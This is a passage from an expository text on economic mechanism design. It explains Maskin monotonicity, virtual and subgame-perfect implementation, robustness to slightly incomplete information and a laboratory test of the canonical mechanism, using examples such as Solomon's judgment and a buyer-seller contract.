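A third party can restore the punishment. Suppose the seller announces what the good is worth. If she says 40, they trade at 40. If she says 100, the buyer can accept that price or challenge it. If he challenges, there is no trade, and he pays 65 to the third party. He and the seller can then negotiate a price of 50 or 20.

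| Buyer's response when the seller says 100 | His payoff if it is worth 100 | His payoff if it is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −60 |
| Challenge | 100 − 65 − 50 = −15 | 40 − 65 − 20 = −45 |

So the buyer challenges only a false claim. Lying would leave the seller with 20 instead of 40, so she tells the truth. Investing now raises her price from 40 to 100, which is worth the cost. The buyer and seller cannot cancel the fine between themselves, because it goes to a third party. He does not need to know what the good is worth, but he must be incorruptible. If he secretly promised to return more than 15 of the 65 to the buyer, the buyer would challenge even an honest seller. Maskin and Moore say it is debatable whether a contract can rule out such collusion.

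If the parties are risk averse, they don't need a third party. After a challenge, the buyer pays the seller a random amount. Suppose it averages 40, but the risk makes it as bad for the buyer as losing 65 for certain and only as good for the seller as gaining 15. The buyer's choices are then the same as in the table. A seller who makes a false claim gets the equivalent of 35, less than the 40 from an honest one. The draw has to be instantaneous, since the parties would otherwise agree to replace it with a fixed sum. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this is feasible.

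Maskin and Moore also disagree about whether fully rational parties can bind themselves to the original contract. Maskin, writing with Jean Tirole, held that they can, and Moore, writing with Oliver Hart, disputed this. If Maskin is right, the buyer and the seller need neither a lottery nor an outsider, and the simple contract with a price of 99 is enough.

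## What to do when a rule is not monotonic

No mechanism can implement a non-monotonic rule in Nash equilibrium. The designer can instead change the rule, accept a small chance of a wrong outcome, assume that the agents reason more carefully than Nash equilibrium requires, or rely on documentary evidence and people's reluctance to lie.

Before accepting any of these drawbacks, the designer should check whether her list of outcomes is too short. Adding payments created the missing preference reversal for the two towns, and it could do the same for King Solomon. Suppose that keeping the baby is worth 100 in money to its mother and 40 to an impostor. An impostor would give up the baby for 70 but the mother would not, so the rule "the baby goes to its mother and nobody pays" is monotonic. The remedies below are for designers who, like Solomon in the original story, have no such outcome to add.

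### Enlarging the rule

The designer can make any rule monotonic by adding outcomes to it. For every pair of states, she finds the outcomes that the rule recommends in the first state and that do not fall behind any other outcome in anyone's ranking when the state changes from the first to the second. She adds those outcomes to the rule's recommendations in the second state. The result is the *smallest monotonic extension* of the rule, because any monotonic rule that recommends everything the original does must also recommend the additions.

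Sometimes a rule's smallest monotonic extension differs little from the rule itself. The market rule's extension is the constrained market rule, and the two seldom differ. If every ranking is possible, including those with ties, the smallest monotonic extension of the strong Pareto rule is the weak Pareto rule.

Plurality loses more when it is extended to be monotonic. Suppose seven voters may rank candidates a, b and c in any strict order, and three of them rank a first. Monotonicity requires the extended rule to recommend a if a would win another election in which no voter has moved a above a rival. In one such election, the other four voters all rank a last, and two of them rank b first and two rank c first. Candidate a wins that election with three first places against two each for b and c, so the extended rule must recommend a in the actual election, even if all four other voters rank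 b first there. A candidate with only two first places never benefits in this way, because the other five first places are divided between two rivals, one of whom must get at least three. The extended rule therefore recommends every candidate with at least three first places. In general, it recommends everyone whose share of first places is at least one divided by the number of candidates, which is a third with three candidates but only a tenth with ten.

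This extended rule satisfies no veto power, so the canonical mechanism implements it. But when two candidates qualify, each is the outcome of some equilibrium, and the designer cannot control which one results.

The extension doesn't help Solomon identify the mother. The extended rule excludes killing the child, but it selects both a (Ann gets the baby) and b (Beth gets the baby), whoever the mother is.

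### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, found that the monotonicity restriction almost disappears if the designer accepts the right outcome with a probability arbitrarily close to one. This is called *virtual* implementation, and it requires that for every ε > 0 there is a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes in every state lie within ε of what the rule recommends. Outcomes are now lotteries, which agents are assumed to rank by expected utility.

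Serrano proves that every ordinal rule is virtually implementable if there are at least three agents and no agent is ever indifferent among all the outcomes. A rule is ordinal here if its recommendations change only when some agent's ranking of lotteries changes.

1. Replace each recommended outcome with a lottery that gives it almost all the probability and gives every other outcome a little. Allow the mechanism to produce only lotteries in which every outcome has some chance.
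2. Suppose the new rule recommends lottery p in state θ and drops it in θ′. Because the rule is ordinal, some agent has a preference reversal somewhere. There are lotteries q and r such that he likes r no better than q in θ but strictly better in θ′. These lotteries may have nothing to do with p.
3. Move the reversal to p. Consider the lottery p + λ(r − q), which shifts the probabilities in p a little way in the direction that leads from q to r. Since every probability in p is positive, all of them stay positive if λ is small enough. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the agent's gain from this shift is λ times his gain from exchanging q for r. That is zero or negative in θ and positive in θ′, so the new rule is monotonic.
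4. An agent can always improve on a lottery of this kind by moving probability from an outcome he likes less to his favourite. Nobody therefore has a top outcome, no veto power holds trivially, and Maskin's theorem applies.

Step 3 fails when an outcome is certain, because no other outcome has any probability to take away. In Solomon's problem, the rule failed the test because Beth's preference between a (Ann gets the baby) and c (the baby is cut in half) reverses in the wrong direction. She prefers c to a only when she is the impostor. If Ann instead gets the baby with probability 0.99 and Solomon has it cut in half with probability 0.01, Beth can ask him to move half of c's probability to a, which she would want only if she were the mother.

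The theorem does not apply to rules that are not ordinal. If the two towns can choose only a site, with no payments, the utilitarian rule cannot be implemented, even approximately.

### A mechanism for Solomon, and a lie that survives it

With two agents, virtual implementation also needs an outcome bad enough to punish conflicting reports, and Solomon has one in d, where everybody dies. Serrano gives him an explicit mechanism. Each woman names the mother twice and adds a whole number. If their first reports conflict, the outcome is d. If both first reports name Ann, she gets the baby with probability 1 − ε, and the second reports decide what happens with the remaining probability ε:

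| Both first reports name Ann | Beth's second report: Ann | Beth's second report: Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's second report: Ann | c | a or c, with equal chances |
| Ann's second report: Beth | d | the numbers decide |

If both first reports name Beth, the rules are the same with the two women exchanged.

In the 2003 working paper, when the remainder depends on the numbers, it is a with probability ¾ and c with probability ¼ if Ann's number is at least as high as Beth's. Otherwise the two probabilities are reversed. This version has an untruthful equilibrium in each state, although Serrano states that the only equilibria are truthful. Suppose that Beth is the mother, that both first reports name Ann, that both second reports name Beth, and that Ann's number is at least as high as Beth's. Both women prefer a to c, Ann because she wants the baby and Beth because she would rather see her child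 alive with Ann than dead. If Ann changed her second report, the remainder would be a with probability only ½. If Beth changed hers, the remainder would be d. Changing a first report brings d for certain, and neither woman gains by changing her number. So Ann, the impostor, gets the baby with probability 1 − ε/4. When Ann is the mother, the mirror image of this lie gives the baby to Beth.

The numbers are meant to create a contest with no equilibrium, which works only if the two women disagree about the prize. They disagree about who should have the baby, but when Beth is the mother they both prefer a to c. The remedy is to give the winner her favourite outcome, so the remainder is a if Ann wins and b if Beth wins. The table checks every combination of second reports when both first reports are "Ann".

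| Ann's second report, Beth's second report | Remainder | If Ann is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ann | c | equilibrium | Beth switches, to get a or c |
| Ann, Beth | a or c | Beth switches, to get c | Ann switches and wins, to get a |
| Beth, Ann | d | Ann switches, to get c | Ann switches, to get c |
| Beth, Beth | winner's favourite | the loser names a higher number | the loser names a higher number |

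Conflicting first reports are never an equilibrium, because either woman can avoid certain death by agreeing with the other. The case where both first reports name Beth is symmetric. So every pure-strategy equilibrium of the repaired mechanism gives the intended outcome, in which the mother gets the baby with probability 1 − ε and Solomon has it cut in half with probability ε.

Virtual implementation requires the king to commit to carrying out the lottery. In exact implementation, terrible outcomes can serve as threats that nobody ever triggers, but here the lottery takes place in equilibrium. At ε = 0.01, one child in a hundred dies even though both women have told the truth and everybody in the room would prefer to stop. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) point out in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that the parties therefore have a reason to renegotiate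 even when everything goes as planned. They note that Abreu and Matsushima acknowledged in 1992 that the planner must be able to commit to outcomes she will know to be very inefficient.

The designer can make the approximation as close as they like, but the incentives shrink along with the error, so agents must respond to smaller differences in probability. At ε = 0.01, a mother who exposes the lie changes her child's chance of dying by half a percentage point. If she ignores changes that small, she has no reason to expose the lie, and it stands. Aghion and colleagues report that Matthew Jackson has shown that virtual implementation can fail if preferences over lotteries are even slightly nonlinear.

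### Assuming more careful play

A designer who wants the exact outcome can assume more about the agents, for instance that they avoid weakly dominated messages. A message is *weakly dominated* if the agent has another that never does worse for him and sometimes does better. Nash equilibrium permits such messages. An *undominated Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody sends one.

Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, take an example from Jackson and Sanjay Srivastava. Agent 1 ranks three outcomes c, a, b in both states. Agent 2 ranks them a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The rule recommends a in state 1 and c in state 2. It is not monotonic, because a falls behind nothing for either agent between state 1 and state 2. Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column:

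| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a |
| Bottom | b | c |

In state 1 the only Nash equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives a. In state 2 both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are equilibria. But agent 2 prefers c to b in this state, so Left is never better for him than Right and is worse if agent 1 plays Bottom. Once he drops Left, only (Bottom, Right) remains, and the outcome is c.

Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava proved in 1991 that with at least three agents and strict preferences, a mechanism can implement in undominated Nash equilibrium any social choice function that satisfies no veto power, even one that is not monotonic.

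The other approach is to let the agents move in turn. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a list of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even points that are never reached in play. Such an equilibrium cannot depend on a threat that an agent would not carry out. When one agent moves at a time, the designer can find the equilibrium by backward induction, working out the last move first.

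Aghion and colleagues explain the idea with an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and a court does not. They want to trade at a price equal to its value. That rule is not monotonic, since a buyer who will pay 10 for a poor good likes the same deal even better for a good one, and the seller's preferences are the same in both cases. The mechanism has three stages:

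1. The buyer announces a value. If he says 14, he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says 10, the seller can accept, in which case he pays 10, or she can challenge.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party, and the seller offers him the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a fair draw decides which of them gets the good.

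| After a challenge | Buyer's payoff, good worth 14 | Buyer's payoff, good worth 10 | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer buys at 6 | 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 | 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 | 15 |
| Buyer refuses | 7 − 9 = −2 | 5 − 9 = −4 | −2 or −4 |

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer buys. The seller expects this and challenges any claim of 10, because the seller then receives 15 instead of 10. The buyer would get −1 by lying and 0 by telling the truth, so he tells the truth. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses, so the seller does not challenge an honest report.

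Backward induction removes one unwanted Nash equilibrium. Suppose the good is worth 14 to the buyer, but he says 10 and plans to refuse to buy if the seller challenges him. Given that plan, the seller does best not to challenge, and the buyer keeps a gain of 4. The plan doesn't hurt him because he never has to carry it out. But if she did challenge, he would rather buy, so backward induction rules out his plan.

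Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that the designer can implement any social choice function in no more than three stages if there are at least three agents and a divisible private good that everybody wants. The same can hold for two agents if the mechanism can waste enough of the private good. They admit that the mechanisms they use for the general case are "far from simple", because the agents move simultaneously at each stage and have an implausibly large choice of messages.

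Simpler procedures exist for particular problems. In *Price & Choose*, Echenique and Núñez (2022) let one party put a price on each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and let the other party choose an option and pay its price. Suppose the upper town sets the prices for the bridge in state 1, where the upstream site is worth 3 to it and the downstream site is worth 1 to the lower town. Its best strategy is to make the lower town indifferent by pricing upstream at −0.5 and downstream at 0.5. The lower town then chooses upstream and receives 0.5. In state 2, where the downstream site is worth 3 to the lower town, the prices are −1.5 and 1.5, and the lower town pays 1.5 for downstream. The bridge goes to the more valuable site in both states, nobody forfeits anything, and no third party is needed. But the designer has to accept whatever payment results, and the town that moves first has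 an advantage unless the towns bid for that role.

Their 2026 "multimatum" uses no money. It implements the compromise between Caesar and Bibulus that failed Maskin's test, the policy that maximizes the lower of their two scores. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or replies with a set of his own, which must be at least as large. If he replies with a set, Caesar must pick a policy from it.

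Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, and Caesar wants a low number and Bibulus a high one. If Caesar offers a set of size s, Bibulus can refuse it and offer everything from 1 − s to 1, from which Caesar will pick 1 − s. The larger Caesar's set is, the less Bibulus gains by refusing it. But a set of size s must contain a policy at least as high as s, and Bibulus can pick the highest. The outcome is therefore at least s or 1 − s, whichever is larger. Caesar does best with s = 0.5, offering everything from 0 to 0.5, and Bibulus picks 0.5.

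If Bibulus is a moderate who wants a policy close to 0.6, Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, a set of size 0.6. Bibulus could reply with the range from 0.4 to 1, but Caesar would pick 0.4 from it, so Bibulus does as well by taking 0.4 at once. (He likes 0.8 equally, but Caesar can break the tie while giving up almost nothing.) In both cases Caesar's offer consists of the policies that Bibulus likes no better than the compromise. Echenique and Núñez prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromises whenever each party could still gain from some small change in policy. The senate doesn't need to know what either man wants, as long as it can measure the size of a set of policies.

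### When the agents are only almost sure

These refinements rely more heavily on complete information than Nash equilibrium does. In Chung and Ely's two-by-two table, agent 2 drops Left in state 2 because he is certain that he prefers c to b. Suppose instead that the two states are equally likely, that agent 1 always knows the state, and that in state 1 agent 2 has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a signal that the state is 2. When agent 2 receives the signal for state 2, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the state is really 1, where he prefers b to c. Left is then strictly better for him than Right if agent 1 plays Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, so Left is no longer dominated. Playing (Top, Left) whatever the signals is therefore an undominated equilibrium, and in state 2 it gives a, where the rule requires c. The same is true for any positive probability of error, however small.

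Doubt does similar damage to the buyer and the seller. Aghion and colleagues suppose that each of them receives a private signal, high or low, about the value of the good. Their table of probabilities depends on a small number ε. With the two values equally likely and ε = 0.01, it becomes:

| True value | Both signals high | Only the buyer's high | Only the seller's high | Both signals low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
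| 14 | 49.995% | 0.0017% | 0.0017% | 0.0017% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 49.495% |

Both signals are correct about 99.5 per cent of the time. When they conflict, the good is almost certainly worth 10.

The mechanism now has an equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the good if she did. Working backwards:

1. In this equilibrium no seller challenges, so if one does, the buyer has to form a view about which seller would do so by mistake. Suppose he concludes that it is a seller with a low signal. If his own signal is high, the two signals conflict, and the odds are 150 to 1 that the good is worth 10. He would buy at 6 only if he expected it to be worth more than 12, so he refuses.
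2. The seller expects a refusal. A challenge would leave her with a loss of at least 2, while accepting his report brings her 10. She accepts, whatever her signal.
3. A buyer with a high signal expects the good to be worth about 13.98. He gains 3.98 by saying 10 and would lose 0.02 by saying 14.

So the buyer pays 10 for a good that both parties are almost sure is worth 14. This equilibrium survives even as ε shrinks and the signals become arbitrarily reliable. Under complete information, the buyer learns nothing from a challenge, so his threat to refuse is not credible. With noisy signals, a challenge can change his belief about the good's value, which makes the threat worth carrying out.

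The buyer's inference is odd, because a seller with a low signal has, if anything, less reason to challenge than one with a high signal. Subgame perfection and its usual extension to games with private information, sequential equilibrium, still allow the buyer to attribute the challenge to a seller with a low signal. The designer could demand more sensible beliefs, but she would then rely on an even more refined theory of how people reason about events that were never supposed to happen.

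Aghion and colleagues prove that if a multi-stage mechanism with finitely many messages implements a rule that is not monotonic, there are arbitrarily small departures from complete information under which some sequential equilibrium leads to a wrong outcome. Chung and Ely prove the corresponding result for undominated Nash equilibrium, provided that agents who are indifferent between two outcomes in one state are indifferent between them in every state.

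Both proofs begin like Maskin's. If a rule violates monotonicity between θ and θ′, any equilibrium that produces the outcome for θ is also a Nash equilibrium in θ′, where that outcome is wrong. A refinement can implement the rule only by excluding this equilibrium in θ′. It does so because some agent, certain that the state is θ′, would not choose as the equilibrium requires, though he might if he were slightly less than certain.

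Monotonic rules don't need the refinement, so they don't run this risk. Chung and Ely show that with at least three agents, slightly stronger versions of Maskin's two conditions, together with an outcome that each agent likes less than the recommended one, are enough for an implementation that still works when agents have small doubts about the state. The same reasoning favours virtual implementation over refinements, since a mechanism that virtually implements a rule also implements a nearby monotonic rule exactly in Nash equilibrium.

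How much this matters depends on what the agents might be unsure of. Chung and Ely show that if every agent knows his own preferences and is unsure only about those of others, a dominated message stays dominated, and the argument from the two-by-two table no longer applies. Consumers trading goods they know well may be in this position.

The buyer and seller also do better in this case, though not perfectly. Suppose the buyer knows exactly what the good is worth, and the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred. Complete honesty is still not an equilibrium. If the buyer were expected to be honest, a seller with a high signal who heard a claim of 10 would conclude that her signal was wrong and would not challenge, so the buyer could lie. But there is an equilibrium in which a buyer whose good is worth 14 lies about 3 per cent of the time and a seller with a high signal challenges about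 four in five claims of 10. As her signal becomes more accurate, the probability that the buyer lies falls towards zero.

Parties to a contract often don't know their own stakes for certain, because those stakes depend on what the other party has done. Chung and Ely consider an agent whose effort determines his employer's future profit, where both observe the effort but no court can. The employer is less averse to risk when she expects to be richer, so her preferences over pay schemes depend on his effort. Under complete information, a contract solved by undominated Nash equilibrium can therefore reward him for it. But if she suspects that he knows slightly more than she does about the profit, and so about her own preferences, only monotonic rules can be implemented. If she prefers a gamble to a fixed wage when she expects low profit, she also prefers it when she expects high profit. Monotonicity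 therefore requires that a fixed wage chosen for high effort also be chosen for low effort, so the contract cannot reward effort.

Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, conclude that a multi-stage mechanism proposed by Maskin and Jean Tirole fails when information is slightly incomplete. Maskin and Tirole had argued that the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe future events in a contract, since the mechanism can elicit the relevant facts later. Kunimoto and Tercieux also conclude that multi-stage mechanisms may have little advantage over simultaneous ones if the designer requires robustness.

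Echenique and Núñez reply that these results do not strictly apply to the multimatum, because its players choose from a continuum of proposals and the theorems assume finitely or countably many messages. This defence is correct but narrow. Aghion and colleagues believe that the result would hold for arbitrary mechanisms under a somewhat weaker notion of equilibrium, and it would then apply to the compromise rule, which is not monotonic. A better defence is that Bibulus presumably knows his own preferences.

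### Evidence and a taste for honesty

Maskin's theorem assumes that every message is equally available in every state and that agents care only about outcomes. If either assumption fails, a designer may be able to implement a rule that isn't monotonic.

The first assumption fails when a party can produce evidence. Suppose the seller can pay 3 for a certificate that the good is worth 14, and nobody can obtain one for a good worth 10. The contract can have the buyer name the value and pay that amount, except that he pays 17 if he says 10 and the seller produces a certificate. If he says 10 when the good is worth 14, the seller will buy the certificate, because she then nets 14 instead of 10. Lying would cost the buyer 3, so he tells the truth and she never has to buy the certificate. When the good is worth 10, she can't get a certificate, so he pays 10. The parties need a court that can recognise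 the certificate, but no fine or third party.

The second assumption fails if agents have even a slight preference for telling the truth when their message doesn't affect the outcome. Navin Kartik and Olivier Tercieux observed in 2012 that this preference makes every social choice function monotonic, if the message counts as part of the outcome. When the energy authority's state changes from 1 to 2, an agent who is equally happy with oil either way switches from preferring "oil, and I said state 1" to preferring "oil, and I said state 2". Every change of state therefore causes a preference reversal.

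The effect appears in a simple design where three agents report the state and the designer ignores a lone dissenter. Under the usual assumptions, every unanimous lie is an equilibrium. If agents slightly prefer honesty, none of these lies is an equilibrium, because each agent can switch to the truth without changing the outcome. But suppose one agent reports the truth and the other two report the same false state, whose recommended outcome they both prefer. If either switched to the truth, the outcome would be the one recommended for the true state. The lie is therefore still an equilibrium if both prefer the false state's outcome by more than they dislike lying.

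The designer therefore needs a more elaborate mechanism, and many mechanisms in this literature again use integer games. She also has to be right about a preference so weak that it affects people's choices only when they are otherwise indifferent. A slight wish to agree with one's neighbour would have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction, and only experiments can show which preference people have.

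## Whether people would play these mechanisms as predicted

Every mechanism described so far relies on the agents playing an equilibrium. Theorists have questioned whether agents would do so when the rules of the game are unnatural, and experimenters have tested whether people do.

### A game with no best reply

Critics of the canonical mechanism usually focus on its integer game, in which whoever names the highest number picks the outcome. Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that this game works by having no equilibrium. When the agents want different outcomes, a higher number would always do better, so no number is a best reply. The proof uses this to rule out unwanted disagreements, but it gives no prediction of what happens if the agents do start to disagree. Whoever then names the highest number can pick any outcome.

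As Serrano says, the integer game is just a method of proof, but that helps a designer only if she can find a better mechanism for her own problem.

The modulo game, in which the sum of the agents' numbers decides who picks the outcome, is finite, so every agent always has a best reply. But John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their messages at random, so no finite mechanism can send disagreeing agents into a game with no equilibrium. The classical results mostly avoid this problem by considering only *pure* strategies, in which each agent picks one message for certain.

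### Three voters who pick numbers at random

Three voters choose between a and b. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a, voter 3 prefers b, and the designer uses the canonical mechanism with the modulo game to implement majority rule. Suppose voters 1 and 2 name a but report that everybody prefers b, while voter 3 names b but reports that everybody prefers a. Each voter names an outcome that majority rule would not select in the state he reports, so these messages cannot form part of a consensus, even if one voter changes his, and the modulo game determines the outcome.

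If each voter picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the sum of the numbers picked by voters 2 and 3, reduced modulo 3 to 1, 2 or 3, is equally likely to take each value. The table shows who wins for each number voter 1 might name.

| Voter 1 names | Others' sum reduces to 1 | Others' sum reduces to 2 | Others' sum reduces to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | voter 2 wins | voter 3 wins | voter 1 wins |
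| 2 | voter 3 wins | voter 1 wins | voter 2 wins |
| 3 | voter 1 wins | voter 2 wins | voter 3 wins |

Every row contains each voter once, so voter 1 wins a third of the time whatever he does, and the same holds for the others. Nobody can gain by changing his message, so this is an equilibrium in *mixed* strategies, and in it b is elected one time in three against the wishes of the majority.

If voters can name any number, however large, this equilibrium disappears, because a voter can always improve his odds by naming a larger one. The designer seems to face a choice between an infinite game in which agents have no best reply and a finite game with an equilibrium she does not want.

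Mixed equilibria can matter even if people don't toss coins before they vote. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that an equilibrium in mixed strategies can be the limit of pure equilibria in nearby games, where the players are slightly unsure of one another's preferences and each acts on his own private leanings. To an outsider, their behaviour looks random. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* that a designer who worries about small gaps in the agents' knowledge therefore has particular reason to worry about mixed equilibria.

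### When the unwanted equilibrium is the better one

Jackson also found a rule for which the mixed equilibrium is the one that players would want. There are two agents and four outcomes. Agent 1 always likes a best, then b, then c and d equally. Agent 2 ranks them a, b, d, c in state 1. In state 2 he likes b best, then a, then c and d equally. The rule recommends a in state 1 and c in state 2, and this mechanism implements it if the agents use only pure strategies:

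| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | c | d | d |
| Middle | d | a | b |
| Bottom | d | b | a |

In state 2 the only pure equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives c. No cell in the lower right block is an equilibrium, because agent 2 would deviate whenever the outcome is a and agent 1 would deviate whenever it is b. But it is a mixed equilibrium for agent 1 to play Middle or Bottom with equal probability and agent 2 to play Centre or Right with equal probability. The outcome is then a or b with equal probability, and both agents prefer either one to c. Jackson proved that every finite mechanism that implements this rule in pure strategies has a mixed equilibrium in state 2 that both agents prefer to c.

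Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022), in *Compellingness in Nash Implementation*, noticed that the example seems to depend heavily on the rule being inefficient, since in state 2 it picks an outcome that both agents rank last, tied with d. They change the preferences so that both agents slightly prefer c to d in state 2, and replace the two-by-two block with k positions arranged in a circle. Each agent picks a position or a separate "exit" message. The outcome is c if both exit, a if they pick the same position, b if agent 2 picks the position after agent 1's, and d otherwise. With two positions, this is Jackson's table.

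A larger wheel makes the chase less attractive. Suppose that in state 2 each agent values his favourite at 1, his second choice at 0.8, c at 0.2 and d at 0. If both pick positions at random on a wheel of two, each expects 0.9, compared with 0.2 from c. On a wheel of ten, they get d eight times in ten, and each expects only 0.18.

Chatterji and his co-authors call an implementation *compelling* if its pure equilibria are all correct and any mixed equilibrium with a different outcome is worse for every agent than the right outcome. They give conditions under which a finite mechanism achieves this without money, so their result can apply to voting. The three-voter example above would not qualify, because voter 3 prefers a one-in-three chance of b to none.

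The approach assumes that people avoid an equilibrium that hurts them all. Maskin used the same reasoning to predict that both agents would tell the joint lie, which they preferred to the truth. Here the assumption helps the designer instead of hurting her, but Nash equilibrium alone does not justify it in either case.

### A finite mechanism for every monotonic function

With money and lotteries, the designer does not need that assumption. Chen and colleagues prove that a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function, including in mixed equilibria, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two agents, and that payments simply add to or subtract from each agent's payoff.

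The two towns and their bridge show how the mechanism works. The designer again wants the more valuable site with no payment, which means upstream in state 1, where the towns value their own sites at 3 and 1, and downstream in state 2, where the values are 1 and 3. Each town sends a message with two parts:

- its own value for the site it wants;
- a description of both towns' values.

The first part of each town's message replaces the number in the canonical mechanism. It has two possible values and the second part has four, so each town has eight possible messages.

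The designer picks one town at random as the reporter and treats the other as the checker. She then applies these rules:

1. If the towns' descriptions agree and the checker has no objection, she builds where the rule says for the reported state.
2. The checker objects if its own value, as given in its first part, would make it prefer a test outcome. Suppose the reporter describes state 1 and the lower town gives its own value as 3. The test outcome is then "downstream, and the lower town pays 2". The designer carries it out with probability 1 − ε.
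3. With the remaining small probability ε, she picks one of the towns at random and chooses for it from a private menu, going by its first part. For the upper town the menu is "upstream for 2" or "downstream for nothing". A town that values the bridge at 3 strictly prefers the first, and a town that values it at 1 strictly prefers the second. Whichever item comes up, both towns also pay a penalty that makes it worse than any ordinary outcome.
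4. If the descriptions differ but the checker does not object, she follows the reporter with probability 1 − ε and uses the menu otherwise.
5. If the reporter describes a combination that cannot occur, such as 3 and 3, she uses the menu for certain.

If the two descriptions disagree about a town, that town also pays a fine η, larger than anything it could gain from the choice of outcome. The other town receives η if its description matches what the first town said in its own first part, and otherwise it pays η too.

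Suppose the state is 2 and both towns claim throughout that it is 1. The bridge goes upstream and the lower town gets 0. If the lower town changes only the first part of its message to 3, then whenever it is the checker it almost certainly gets a bridge worth 3 and pays 2. It pays no fine because the descriptions still agree, so the lie is not an equilibrium.

The general proof covers agents who randomise, because it considers every message that an agent sends with any positive probability:

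1. If there is any chance that the descriptions will differ or that somebody will object, the menus may come into play, and then only the truth is optimal in the first part. An agent lies there only when he is certain that it makes no difference.
2. If an agent's first part is certainly true, everyone else must describe him truthfully or risk the fine. He must then describe himself truthfully too, because otherwise he would pay it.
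3. All the descriptions agree. If every first part is true, this follows from step 2. If some agent might lie in his first part, step 1 requires the others to agree with him, and the fines deter him from varying his own description.
4. Nobody objects to the agreed state. An objection would bring the menus into play, so everybody's first part would be true, and by step 2 the agreed state would be the true one. But no agent has a test outcome that he prefers when the reported state is true.
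5. If the agreed state called for the wrong outcome, monotonicity would give some agent a profitable objection. So the outcome is right.

In equilibrium nobody pays anything. The fines can be large in the general mechanism, but with three or more agents Chen and colleagues can make them arbitrarily small if the function is monotonic without payments. With at least three agents whose preferences can vary independently, the designer can drop the two-part message and simply ask each agent to report the state. Their mechanism also still works when the agents are very slightly unsure of the state.

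This result answers the criticism of the integer game in settings with money, and proves what Serrano hoped for when the rule is single-valued. A version for rules with several outcomes needs at least three agents. The result relies on assumptions that a designer may not be able to check, including that agents rank lotteries by expected utility and that she can collect the fines.

### Learning the equilibrium

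Even a well-behaved mechanism is demanding if players have to work out the steps above. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* drops that requirement and studies what happens when people merely learn from experience. Suppose that after each round a player works out, for each message he did not send, how much more he would have earned by sending it in every past round in which he sent his latest message. The larger this regret, the more likely he is to switch to that message. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that when everybody behaves this way, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over lists of messages such that a player who knows only his own message in the list has no reason to send a different one.

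Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the designer must ensure the intended outcome in more equilibria. The paper shows that monotonicity is still enough. Its finite mechanism uses lotteries and payments, much like the one for the two towns, except that each agent reports the whole state twice and the designer may pair an agent with himself. In a simulated trade, a buyer and a seller who follow the regret rule reach the intended outcome without knowing each other's preferences.

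That would free the designer from having to assume complete information if the agents could play many times in the same state, but the owner and the contractor cannot. Agents also make mistakes while learning, so in the early rounds they may quite often pay fines that nobody pays in equilibrium.

### Three people in a laboratory

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested the canonical mechanism with a modulo game on 60 people at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in groups of three, and no group ever had the same members twice. There were three states and three outcomes. Every player ranked the outcomes in alphabetical order starting from his favourite, with a following c, so his favourite determined his whole ranking:

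| State | Player 1's favourite | Player 2's favourite | Player 3's favourite | The rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | a | b | c | a |
| Yellow | b | c | a | c |
| Green | c | a | b | b |

A player earned 1,500 pesetas for his favourite outcome, 1,000 for his second and 500 for his last, and the experimenters paid for one round drawn at random. They drew a coloured card to determine the state, then showed everyone the colour and the full table of payoffs, so the players knew the state and one another's payoffs, as complete information requires. Each player then announced a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3.

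The rule always gives one player his favourite, one his second choice and one his last. If two players report truthfully, the third can change the outcome only if he is already getting his favourite, so a player who gets his second or last choice loses nothing by lying. In a second version of the game, the experimenters fined a player 100 or 200 pesetas if he alone disagreed with the other two, which made telling the truth each player's only best reply to truthful reports.

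| | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that got the right outcome | 68 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Groups in a pure equilibrium | 13 | 20 |
| Groups that needed the modulo game | 18 | 7 |
| Truthful reports when the rule gives the player his favourite | 93% | 90% |
| Truthful reports when it gives him his second choice | 55% | 66% |
| Truthful reports when it gives him his last choice | 23% | 44% |

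A planner who always chose the outcome for the most common colour would have been right at most 60 per cent of the time in any session, so the mechanism did extract information. But groups seldom played as the theory predicts. Everybody tells the truth in a pure equilibrium, but this happened in only 13 groups out of 100. Most groups got the right outcome because two truthful reports out of three are enough.

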